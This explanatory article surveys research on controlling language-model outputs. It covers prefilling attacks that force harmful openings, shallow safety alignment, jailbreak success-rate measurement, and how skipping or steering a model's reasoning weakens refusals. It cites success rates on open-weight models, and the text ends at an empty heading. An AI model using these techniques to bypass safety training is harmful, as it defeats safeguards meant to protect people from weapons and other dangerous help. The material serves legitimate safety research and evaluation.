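# How far an attacker can control the middle of a language model's response

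## What does it mean to control the middle of a response?

A large language model takes a prompt from a person or another program and produces a response that continues or answers it. Developers train most such models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with weapons, and researchers have spent several years documenting ways around that training, known as jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks target the beginning of the response. Controlling the middle means deciding what appears, say, two hundred words into an answer when the model itself writes the text before and after. How hard that is depends on the order in which the model writes and on which parts of the process the attacker can influence.

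### Writing from left to right

Models read and write tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define a token as an element of a finite dictionary, and a sentence as a sequence of tokens that closes with a special end marker. Most language models are autoregressive: they write one token at a time from left to right, and each prediction depends on everything before it. Let x stand for the prompt and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the tokens of the response y. The probability of the whole response is then a product of one-token predictions:

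P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it shows why long exact phrases are hard to obtain. If a model gives each token of a ten-token phrase a probability of 0.9, given the tokens before it, the whole phrase has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

To choose a token, the decoding software converts the model's scores for every token in the dictionary into probabilities, then draws a token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors likely tokens. When it is near zero, the software almost always draws the most likely token, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more common. The software then adds the token to the text, and the model predicts the next one. Because the draw is random, the same prompt can lead to different responses, so an attacker can usually make a particular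 response more likely but can't guarantee it.

An autoregressive model cannot change tokens it has already written. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, point out that the model chooses each token without access to later ones, and that an early error stays in the text and affects everything after it. The model can write a correction further on, but its later predictions still depend on the mistaken words.

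The probability of a given token at position 21 of a response is an average over every run of twenty tokens that could come before it, weighted by each run's probability. With a dictionary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ such runs. Almost all of them are gibberish with negligible weight, but many sensible ones remain, and an attacker who can only write the prompt has to influence position 21 through all of them at once.

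### Filling in blanks

A masked diffusion model starts with a response that is all blanks and fills them in over several steps. The best-known open example is LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model that Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. In training, they hid a random share of the tokens in each text and had the model predict them from the visible tokens on either side. The user sets the length of a response before generation begins. In each denoising step, the model predicts a token for every blank at once. The decoding software keeps some of these predictions, turns the rest back into blanks, and runs the model again.

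Keeping a prediction is called commitment. In standard decoding, a committed token does not change. The table below follows an invented run with eight tokens, including the full stop. The prompt is "When does the library open?", and the software commits two tokens per step.

| Step | Tokens committed (position) | Response after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | □ □ □ □ □ □ □ □ |
| 1 | "library" (2), full stop (8) | □ library □ □ □ □ □ . |
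| 2 | "The" (1), "opens" (3) | The library opens □ □ □ □ . |
| 3 | "at" (4), "weekdays" (7) | The library opens at □ □ weekdays . |
| 4 | "nine" (5), "on" (6) | The library opens at nine on weekdays . |

In step 1 the model predicted all eight tokens, and the software discarded six of the predictions. Before step 3 the sentence could have ended "on weekdays" or "every day". Once "weekdays" was in position 7, "on" became a likely choice for position 6. The model then chose an earlier word based partly on a later one, which cannot happen when a model writes strictly from left to right.

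If the software had filled positions 6 and 7 in the same step, it might have produced "every weekdays". Zhong, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* that such errors occur because tokens filled in the same step cannot depend on each other.

Decoders differ in how many tokens they commit at a time. *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) describes two popular rules based on confidence, which is the probability the model assigns to its most likely token at a position. One rule commits a fixed number of the most confident predictions in each step. The other commits every prediction above a set threshold, so decoding is faster where confidence is high.

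In low-confidence remasking, the fixed-number rule, "remasking" means that the decoder discards predictions it has just made. Tokens from earlier steps stay in place, as the decoding rule in *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows. Kuleshov and colleagues explain that plain masked diffusion does not train the model to revise, and that developers have added revision by turning some committed tokens back into blanks. They also describe uniform-state models, such as Google's Gemma Diffusion, which start from random tokens instead of blanks and can change any position at any step. Committed tokens therefore stay fixed in standard masked diffusion but not in every diffusion model, so an attack or defence that relies on commitment may not carry over.

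Most practical versions of these models divide a long response into blocks and finish each block before starting the next. Kuleshov and colleagues list block sizes of 16 tokens for NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion, 32 for LLaDA and 256 for Gemma Diffusion. The blocks are still generated left to right, and Zhong and colleagues found that the order within blocks was also close to left to right on mathematics and code.

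### An exact phrase or a kind of content

An attacker with exact control can make the model produce a specific phrase at a specific position, such as six particular tokens starting at token 41. An attacker with semantic control can make it produce a certain kind of content somewhere after the opening, in any wording. Soatto and colleagues treat a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent, even if they don't share any tokens. In these terms, exact control requires one particular member of the class at one position, while semantic control requires only some member of the class at any suitable position.

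An attacker can have much more semantic control than exact control. Suppose an attacker wants a model's review of a phone to disparage the battery. If twenty wordings would do this, and each could begin at any of thirty positions, there are 600 combinations. If each combination has a probability of 0.001, and no review contains more than one, the review disparages the battery with probability 0.6. The attacker then has semantic control over most responses, but a particular wording appears at a particular position in only one response in a thousand, so the attacker has almost no exact control.

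Whether an attacker needs exact control over the text depends on who or what reads the response. Software that scans for a fixed string may react only to that string, but a person looking for harmful advice can use any clear version of it.

Soatto and colleagues also studied in theory how far prompts can steer a model. They conclude that for any meaning, some prompt can lead a well-trained model to reach it with at least a small probability, and almost certainly under further conditions. The conclusion depends on their assumptions about what a well-trained model is, and they did not test it by attacking real systems. It is also about meanings, so it gives no reason to expect that an attacker can place a chosen string at a chosen position.

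### What the attacker can touch

Attacks on the middle of a response differ most in the access they assume.

| Level of access | What the attacker can fix | Who typically has it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | The prompt | Users of a hosted model, for instance on a chat website |
| Response opening | The prompt and the first tokens of the response | Customers of some APIs; anyone running open weights |
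| Fixed text within the response | Tokens at chosen positions, while the model fills the rest | Customers of infilling services, in a limited form; anyone running open weights |
| Decoding process | How tokens are drawn, which ones to commit and in what order | People running open weights |

Providers differ in what they permit through an API (application programming interface), the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the provider's machines. Fixing the opening of a response, known as prefilling, has ordinary uses. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* presents it as a way to make the model answer in Python code. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, recommended it for enforcing data formats and keeping a character consistent in role-play. Anthropic dropped the option with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February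 2026, according to the release notes in its *Claude Platform* (2026). On the newer Claude Fable 5.2, a request with a prefilled response returns an error, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells customers to leave out temperature and related settings. Those customers have little more than prompt-only access, apart from structured outputs, a feature that holds the response to a data format the customer chooses.

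Infilling means that a model writes a missing passage between pieces of fixed text. Programmers use it to complete code, and DeepSeek's *FIM Completion API (Beta)* and Mistral's *FIM* provide it ("FIM" stands for "fill in the middle"). The customer controls the text around the gap, but the model still writes the middle. Whoever runs a masked diffusion model can control the middle more directly, by placing chosen tokens at any positions before the first denoising step. The model then fills in the blanks around them.

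Open weights are model files that anyone can download. Whoever runs them controls the software that draws and commits tokens, and so has all four levels of access. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, add that this person can also switch off the external filters that protect hosted models, which leaves the model's own training as the main safeguard. An attack that needs this much access may be serious for open models but irrelevant to a chat website that runs the same model.

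### A model with three openings

A toy model makes it possible to compare these levels in numbers. Asked a certain question, it begins its response in one of three ways. Opening A has probability 0.5, opening B 0.3 and opening C 0.2. A phrase that the attacker wants then appears later in the response with probability 0.6 after A, 0.1 after B and 0 after C. If the attacker does nothing, the phrase appears with probability

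0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.33

An attacker who can prefill the response forces opening A, which nearly doubles the probability of the phrase, to 0.6. Four responses in ten still lack the phrase, and neither of the other two openings would do better. Prefilling changes which opening the model continues from, but not the model's predictions after that opening. The attacker could extend the forced opening until it included the phrase, but would then be writing everything up to that point by hand.

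With prompt-only access, the attacker looks for a prompt that makes A more likely. If a new prompt raises A to 0.8 and leaves B and C at 0.1 each, the phrase appears with probability 0.49. The prompt may also raise or lower the 0.6, because every later prediction depends on the prompt too. So prompt-only access is weaker than prefilling in this example, but not necessarily in others.

If the attacker can fix text within the response, the phrase is certain to appear, and only the text around it can vary. In the original calculation, opening A contributed 0.30 of the total 0.33. A model that filled in the opening after seeing the phrase should therefore choose A with probability 0.30 / 0.33, or about 0.91, and should never choose C. This holds for an ideal model, whose predictions are all consistent with one another. *Low-Confidence Remasking Traps Flexibility* (2026) states that under this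 condition the order of filling doesn't affect the distribution of results. Committing several tokens in a single step already departs from this ideal.

To see the effect of refusal training in the same example, suppose the request is harmful and opening C is a refusal. Struppek and colleagues describe how safety training often teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability directly after a harmful prompt. If training raises the probability of C to 0.98 and leaves A and B at 0.01 each, the phrase appears with probability 0.007, and the model looks safe to an ordinary user. But if training changed only the choice of opening, which researchers call shallow alignment, an attacker who forces opening A still gets the phrase with probability 0.6.

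### Counting successes

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful response according to a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of typical refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model. These judges normally assess the response as a whole, so the success rate measures semantic control but does not indicate where in the response the harmful content appeared.

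Rates from different papers are also hard to compare, partly because the papers use different judges. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open models with the same fifty harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. One attack translates the request into a language with little training data. It succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when success meant the absence of listed refusal phrases, in 94 according to a trained classifier, and in 4 according to a language model that checked whether the response was specific and convincing. The researchers then read the fifty final responses from one of the models, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which the phrase list had counted as success. The classifier was more lenient than the language model on this attack but stricter on another, which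 wraps the request in layers of fiction. There the classifier found no successes and the language model found 56. Nguyen and colleagues did not have a human label for each response, so they could not say how often each judge was wrong.

The number of attempts matters about as much. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines the rate as the number of violating responses divided by the number of responses evaluated. Many other studies count a request as broken if any of several responses passes the judge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. In the toy model, five attempts raise the rate from 0.33 to 0.86 without any attack, and from 0.6 to 0.99 with the forced opening. The attack's apparent advantage shrinks from 0.27 to 0.13, although the model's behaviour on each attempt hasn't changed.

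Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The reported success rate was 89% for an attack that varied the decoding settings and 31% for one that added an adversarial suffix (a string found by optimisation) to the prompt. But the 89% was based on the best of 392 responses per request, and the 31% on a single response. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B, fifty times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as a success.

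For this reason a rate means little without a baseline from the same number of attempts. In their study of forced openings, Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of opening in five variants each, for 115 attempts per request, and then sent the plain request 115 times as a baseline. Without a forced opening, the open model DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful response at least once to 83% of the requests, which leaves little room for an attack to raise that rate. For prefilling, the study reports both the share of requests on which at least one of the 23 kinds of opening succeeded and the share for the best single kind.

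A judge's errors can make two equally harmful models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which two models each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, the measured rate of harmful responses is 60%. If the figures for the second model are 76% and 16%, its measured rate is 46%, and a reader would conclude that it is safer.

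Finally, some test requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden requests. One was a question about tips for using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

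## Why do the first tokens decide so much of what follows?

In the toy model, refusal training changed how often each opening appeared but not what followed it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that real safety training comes close to this, and named the pattern shallow safety alignment.

They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned models that developers made from them by further training. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The aligned models almost always began with the same few words of refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and an aligned version of Google's Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

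### A base model with a refusal to continue

Qi and colleagues fixed a short refusal at the start of each response and let two base models continue from there. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the most effective of the five openings they tried, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. "I apologize" alone lowered the rates to 14.4% and 14.1%, perhaps because an apology can lead into many things other than a refusal.

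Neither base model had been through safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining usually goes on declining. A developer could therefore make a model look safe by making refusal openings likely and changing little else. The experiment shows that this shortcut is possible, but it can't show whether developers' training actually works this way.

### Comparing two models token by token

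To find out, Qi and colleagues measured how much an aligned model's predictions differ from its base model's at each position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For position k of a response y to a prompt x, it is

KL(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × ln [P_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

where the sum runs over every token v in the dictionary. The result is zero if the two models make identical predictions, and it grows as they move apart. Both models read the same text up to position k, so only their next prediction can differ.

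Suppose for simplicity that the next token either refuses or complies. At position 1, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.98 and the base model with probability 0.2, which gives a divergence of about 1.48. Ten tokens into a harmful answer, the aligned model switches to refusing with probability 0.25 and the base model with probability 0.2. The divergence there is about 0.007, so safety training has made almost no difference.

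Qi and colleagues had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests, then gave these answers to both the base and aligned models. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence between the two models was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. So once a harmful answer is under way, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would.

KL divergence reflects every change that training makes, including changes of style. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. They also counted the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one, most of which were punctuation, formatting and common words. The count fell from about 45 to 35 on harmful requests with forced openings,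 but it also fell from about 30 to 25 on harmless ones, so at least part of the decline is unrelated to safety. The count compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 aligned model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

Qi and colleagues found stronger evidence when they tried to remove Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training by training it further on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's predictions had changed most at the first few tokens. In a related run, they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and barely constrained later ones. With the penalty, the success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. Protecting five tokens preserved most of the model's measured safety, which is hard to explain unless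 much of that safety depends on them.

### An aligned model with a harmful start

Researchers have also run the refusal experiment in reverse, fixing the start of a harmful answer and letting an aligned model continue. Qi and colleagues found that the share of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they fixed more tokens. *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on a newer model.

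| Harmful tokens fixed at the start | Llama-2-7B-Chat (Qi and colleagues) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Fang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | not reported |
| 10 | 51.5% | 81.5% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 78.8% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 68.5% |

Five tokens account for most of the effect on Llama 2, and increasing the number from 20 to 40 adds almost nothing. On Llama 3, the rate falls as the forced text gets longer. The two columns come from separate studies, so they do not show which model is weaker, but both models are vulnerable.

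Starting Llama 2's responses with harmful tokens made harmful responses far more likely, but even with 40 such tokens in place, 43% of responses did not count as harmful.

### Why training concentrates on the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates example responses written by people. Nobody naturally writes a response that starts to give harmful instructions and then refuses, so the examples don't include any. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses and training rewards the better ones. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one. If one response in 10,000 opened harmfully, 100,000 training responses would include only about ten chances to learn to switch to a refusal.

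Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out the reinforcement learning half of this explanation mathematically. Let hₜ be the harm to expect from the finished response, given its first t tokens. Each new token changes this expectation by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. Young defines the harm information at position t as the average squared change:

Iₜ = E[Δₜ²]

The training signal at a position is the covariance between hₜ and the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen token more likely, so the model can learn from a choice of token only if some choices lead to more harm than others. Young proves that harm information limits the size of this signal. If the first k tokens determine whether a response is harmful, every later position has zero harm information and receives no signal from the harm score. Young calls the smallest such k the harm horizon.

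The toy model shows what happens before that limit. We treat the attacker's phrase as the harm and score a response 1 if it contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Before refusal training, the choice of opening has harm information of 0.074 and the later tokens together have 0.147, so the later tokens decide about two thirds of the outcome. Once training has raised the probability of the refusal opening to 0.98, the figures are 0.0037 and 0.0033. The later tokens' information has fallen to about a forty-fifth of what it was because responses now rarely start with the openings after which later choices matter. The phrase still follows opening A with probability 0.6.

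This gradual version fits the experiments better than a strict harm horizon does. After 40 forced tokens, Llama 2's responses could still turn out harmful or harmless, so those tokens had not fully determined the harm. But harm information is averaged over responses the model itself produces, which very rarely begin this way. Young concludes that neither more data nor better optimisation can deepen alignment while the training objective stays the same. The proof treats the measure of harm as fixed and known, whereas developers estimate it with a reward model that makes errors. Young also notes that the result describes where training applies pressure. A base model may happen to behave safely at later positions without that pressure.

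Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why training on written refusals also changes a model so little beyond their opening. As the refusal experiment showed, a base model can already continue a refusal. If it gives the next word a probability of 0.95, training can add at most 0.05. At the first token, the base model may well favour a compliant response, so there is much more to correct. The argument covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

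Their proof assumes that beyond some position, the base model gives each next token a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of its later predictions to training is then below C√(2ε), where C is a limit on how strongly the model's raw scores respond to changes in its parameters. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 0.14C. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off, and the researchers argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. But at a probability of 0.5, the bound is C, which holds for any model. The measurements support the general idea, but the theorem guarantees little at realistic probabilities.

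Bach and colleagues propose that the training signal is weaker for later tokens because of their position. Early tokens influence every later prediction, while late tokens depend on long chains of earlier text that dilute what training can change. This probably isn't a sufficient explanation, because models trained on long documents with the same kind of token-by-token loss still learn to predict late passages well. Refusals seem to be special because their later tokens contain little that the model hasn't already learned.

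Kao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models*, ask how deep safety training should go but do not explain why it stays shallow. They model a response as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one, and assume that a model never leaves a refusal once it has started one. Lyu and colleagues found that responses that opened with a refusal could still turn harmful later, so this assumption can fail when an attacker can write into the response.

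### When the decision comes later

If training changes a model most where it decides between refusing and complying, moving the decision should move the largest changes too. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the decision comes later than usual. The model first writes an assessment of the request, then a token that records its decision, then the reply. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and fades afterwards. Overwriting the decision can make the reply safer or less safe. This fits Young's account well and suggests that the first tokens matter so much in ordinary chat models because the decision usually happens there.

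Training can also spread the change further into the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a divergence that stays high throughout responses to harmful requests and low on general ones. Qi and colleagues also raised the divergence at later positions by training on responses that start with harmful text and then refuse. A high divergence shows only that predictions have changed, so it still takes tests with forced openings to establish whether the model has become safer.

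A model may also recognise harm without its behaviour reflecting this. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signs of a safety assessment inside the model persist and grow stronger as a response gets longer. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds the evidence compatible with the shallow-alignment hypothesis in selected models, but not enough to show that training after the base stage affects only style. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) considers it well supported that such training is shallow, and calls deep alignment an open challenge. Part of the disagreement is over what "shallow" means. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) calls alignment shallow when a model refuses without reasoning about the request, a definition with no direct connection to token positions.

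### What the opening leaves undecided

All these experiments measure semantic control, not exact control. An opening could almost completely determine whether a model refuses without fixing the wording and details of its answer.

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated from the entropy of the model's predictions. A model choosing evenly among twelve tokens has a branching factor of 12. Alignment reduced the factor two to fivefold overall, and as much as tenfold at the start of a response, from 12 to 1.2. The factor also usually fell as the text went on, in both base and aligned models.

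These numbers help explain why the opening of a response has so much influence. In another test, Yang and colleagues had a large base model write responses, with a small aligned model supplying single words where the base model was unsure. Most of these words came early in the response, and they were enough to narrow the base model's later choices. The base model already seems able to write within this narrower range, and a few words can lead it to do so.

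Even a low branching factor leaves many possible texts. A model that kept to a branching factor of 1.2 for 100 tokens would have 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, effective continuations. An attacker who forces an opening may know that most of these comply with the request without knowing which one the model will write.

Later tokens can also change the course of a response. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that replacing one token with another likely one can sometimes lead to a very different outcome, but that most such replacements affect only surface features. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor jumped when Yang and colleagues replaced the preceding text with random tokens, then fell again as the model continued.

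## How reliably does a forced opening steer the rest?

Normally the first token of a response comes from the model's predictions given the prompt alone, P(· | x). With prefilling, someone else supplies the first k tokens, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and generation starts at position k + 1:

yₖ₊₁ ~ P(· | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The symbol ~ means that the decoding software draws the token on the left from the predictions on the right. The software draws all later tokens in the usual way, so the chain rule still holds for them and only the first k factors drop out. As in the toy model, forcing an unlikely opening makes it certain but doesn't change the model's predictions for what follows it.

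Most uses of prefilling are harmless. Anthropic used to recommend it for skipping introductory remarks, for example. A program that needs a list in JSON, a common data format, can also start the response with an opening square bracket, and the model will probably continue with the list. The list may still be invalid, because the model chooses everything after the bracket. Anthropic now offers structured outputs, which guarantee the format. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, structured outputs left beta for three Claude models on 29 January 2026, a week before the company released its first model without prefilling.

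### A test on fifty open models

The forced text in the earlier experiments came from real harmful answers. An attacker usually has no such answer and has to make up an opening. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues tested how well made-up openings work on 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used the 179 requests in ClearHarm, a dataset of unambiguously harmful requests that concentrates on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each request, another language model wrote five variants of most of the 23 kinds of opening.

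Two language models judged each response. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the response would help with the harmful activity, and the other labelled it harmful or harmless. A response counted as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second labelled it harmful. Neither judge was given the forced opening, so the attacker's own words could not count towards the harm.

The table gives the share of requests with at least one success. The columns for plain requests give this share for the same number of attempts without a forced opening.

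| Model | Plain request, 5 attempts | Best kind of opening, 5 variants | Plain request, 115 attempts | All 23 kinds, 115 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 91.1% | 67.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

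Two other large models fit the same pattern, with the best kind of opening succeeding on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the clear exception among the large models, but an attacker who tried every opening still got something harmful for three in four requests.

Qwen3-Next Thinking's lower rate depends partly on the rule that both judges must accept the same response. With the best kind of opening, its rate is 87.7% under the first judge alone, 97.2% under the second alone, and 32.4% under both together. The rule makes little difference for Qwen3-Next Instruct, since its rate under the first judge alone is 88.8%. Struppek and colleagues describe the combined rate as a conservative lower bound.

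Success rates also depend on the choice of requests. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests that also covers disinformation, hate and non-violent crime, DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 21.7% of plain requests in 115 attempts, compared with 83.2% on ClearHarm. The best kind of opening succeeded on 66.8% of StrongREJECT requests, compared with 96.1% on ClearHarm.

### How many of the attempts worked?

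If a request counts as a success when any of five variants of the opening works, a published success rate of 90% can mean that anywhere from 18% to 90% of the individual responses are harmful. The share is 90% if all five variants succeed on the same 90% of requests, and 18% if only one variant succeeds on each of those requests.

If 115 openings each had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one would work for about 99% of requests. A rate near 100% therefore means that almost every request has at least one opening that works, but it doesn't measure how reliably a particular opening works.

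Repetition alone doesn't explain the higher success rates. With 115 attempts in both conditions, Qwen3-Next Instruct's rate rose from 7.3% for plain requests to 97.2% with a forced opening. For DeepSeek-R1, the comparison over five attempts is more informative than the one over 115, because so many of its plain requests eventually succeed.

The "best kind" of opening was also chosen in hindsight, separately for each model. Struppek and colleagues compared the kinds across six large models. The most successful kind had an average success rate of 73.7%, compared with 47.1% for agreement that named the topic of the request and 19.6% for a generic phrase of agreement. Openings that scrambled the text were among the least effective. Success rates also differed widely between models. The kind that ranked third overall succeeded on 96.1% of requests for one model and 11.7% for another. An attacker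 who can use only one kind, without testing the model first, should expect lower success rates than the best-kind rates in the table.

Someone running an open model can easily try 115 openings, but then has to work out which responses are good. Struppek and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were factually correct, but they expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. An attacker who lacks the expertise to judge the answers would have to rely on the same assumption.

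### Larger models

Larger models were generally no harder to steer. In the Llama 3 family, five attempts without a forced opening produced a harmful response to 64.2% of requests on the 1B model and 23.5% on the 405B model, so the larger model was much better at refusing. With the most effective kind of forced opening, the rates rose to 87.2% and 91.1%. The two models belong to different releases, Llama 3.2 and 3.1, so size is not the only difference between them.

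In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models were more vulnerable. With all openings available, the attack success rate rose from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that vulnerability depends more on a model's training data and safety training than on its size.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write their reasoning between special markers before giving the final answer. An attacker can therefore force the opening of the reasoning, or skip the reasoning and force the opening of the final answer.

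When Struppek and colleagues forced the start of the reasoning, models from the DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi families often wrote the harmful content in the reasoning and then refused in the final answer. The forced opening steered the reasoning, but often not the answer that followed. The researchers count these cases as successes because the reasoning usually contained well-organised instructions or code. Anyone running an open model can read the reasoning, but a user of a service that hides it would see only the refusal.

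By contrast, GPT-OSS, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, usually refused even after a forced opening, with reasoning that included a statement that the request was not allowed. For the 120B model, all 115 openings together succeeded on only 25.1% of requests. But when the researchers left the reasoning stage empty and forced the start of the final answer, the success rate reached 100%.

The next table compares the two positions, with five attempts in every column.

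| Model | Plain request, with reasoning | Plain request, reasoning skipped | Best kind, in the reasoning | Best kind, reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 7.8% | 96.1% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 16.2% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6% | 14.5% | 17.3% | 90.5% |

Skipping the reasoning made GPT-OSS more likely to answer a plain harmful request, so much of its refusal seems to happen during reasoning. Skipping it had the opposite effect on the other two models, probably because some of their harmful text appeared in the reasoning. A reasoning stage can therefore weaken the effect of an opening, but only if the model uses it to assess the request and the attacker can't remove it. The newer Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next models largely ignored the attempt to skip the reasoning.

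Openings tailored to a specific model's way of reasoning also weakened this protection. One such opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests to GPT-OSS-120B without skipping the reasoning stage. Another raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32.4% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the researchers also cut the reasoning short.

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the hosted model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic found that turning off extended thinking or setting the model to low effort made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. This finding concerns ordinary requests, not forced openings, and the card gives no rates for it.

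### Where the opening loses its hold

A model can follow a forced opening and still not provide what the attacker wanted. The first judge sorted harmful responses into categories, including partial information, harmful alternatives to what was requested, and answers that merely failed to refuse fully. The last kind typically scored too low to count as successes. Skipping the reasoning stage often produced less detailed answers, even where the success rate was high.

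Struppek and colleagues also compared forced openings with a more drastic method, editing a model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. They took the best response per request from each method and had GPT-5.2 compare the two on clarity, completeness and depth. For GPT-OSS-120B, it chose the response with the forced opening in 86.9% of cases. For Qwen3-Next Instruct and Thinking, it chose the edited model's response in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. Forcing the opening evidently made the Qwen models' responses less detailed than they could have been. The researchers call this comparison preliminary, and because it used only the best responses, it doesn't show how poor a typical one might be.

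Harmless tests measure lost ability more clearly. Without a forced opening, GPT-OSS-120B solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of mathematics questions. With the reasoning stage left empty, almost every kind of opening lowered its accuracy, by 10 to 54 percentage points. The three kinds that worked best on harmful requests lowered it by 17.4, 37.7 and 33.9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. The tailored opening, which kept the reasoning, reduced accuracy by only 4.8 points on mathematics and 4.1 on science.

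Both Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on mathematics with most kinds of opening, so GPT-OSS's losses seem to come mainly from skipping the reasoning. This may matter less for the many harmful requests that need facts more than reasoning. It could matter more for highly specialised technical requests, which the study did not include.

Even a successful attacker chooses very little of the wording. Successful responses from GPT-OSS with the reasoning skipped averaged 1,754 tokens, so a forced opening of 20 tokens would make up about 1% of a response of that length.

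Struppek and colleagues propose studying attacks that force new text each time a model starts refusing again. This might restore the attacker's influence, but the attacker would need access to the middle of the response.

### Which providers allow it

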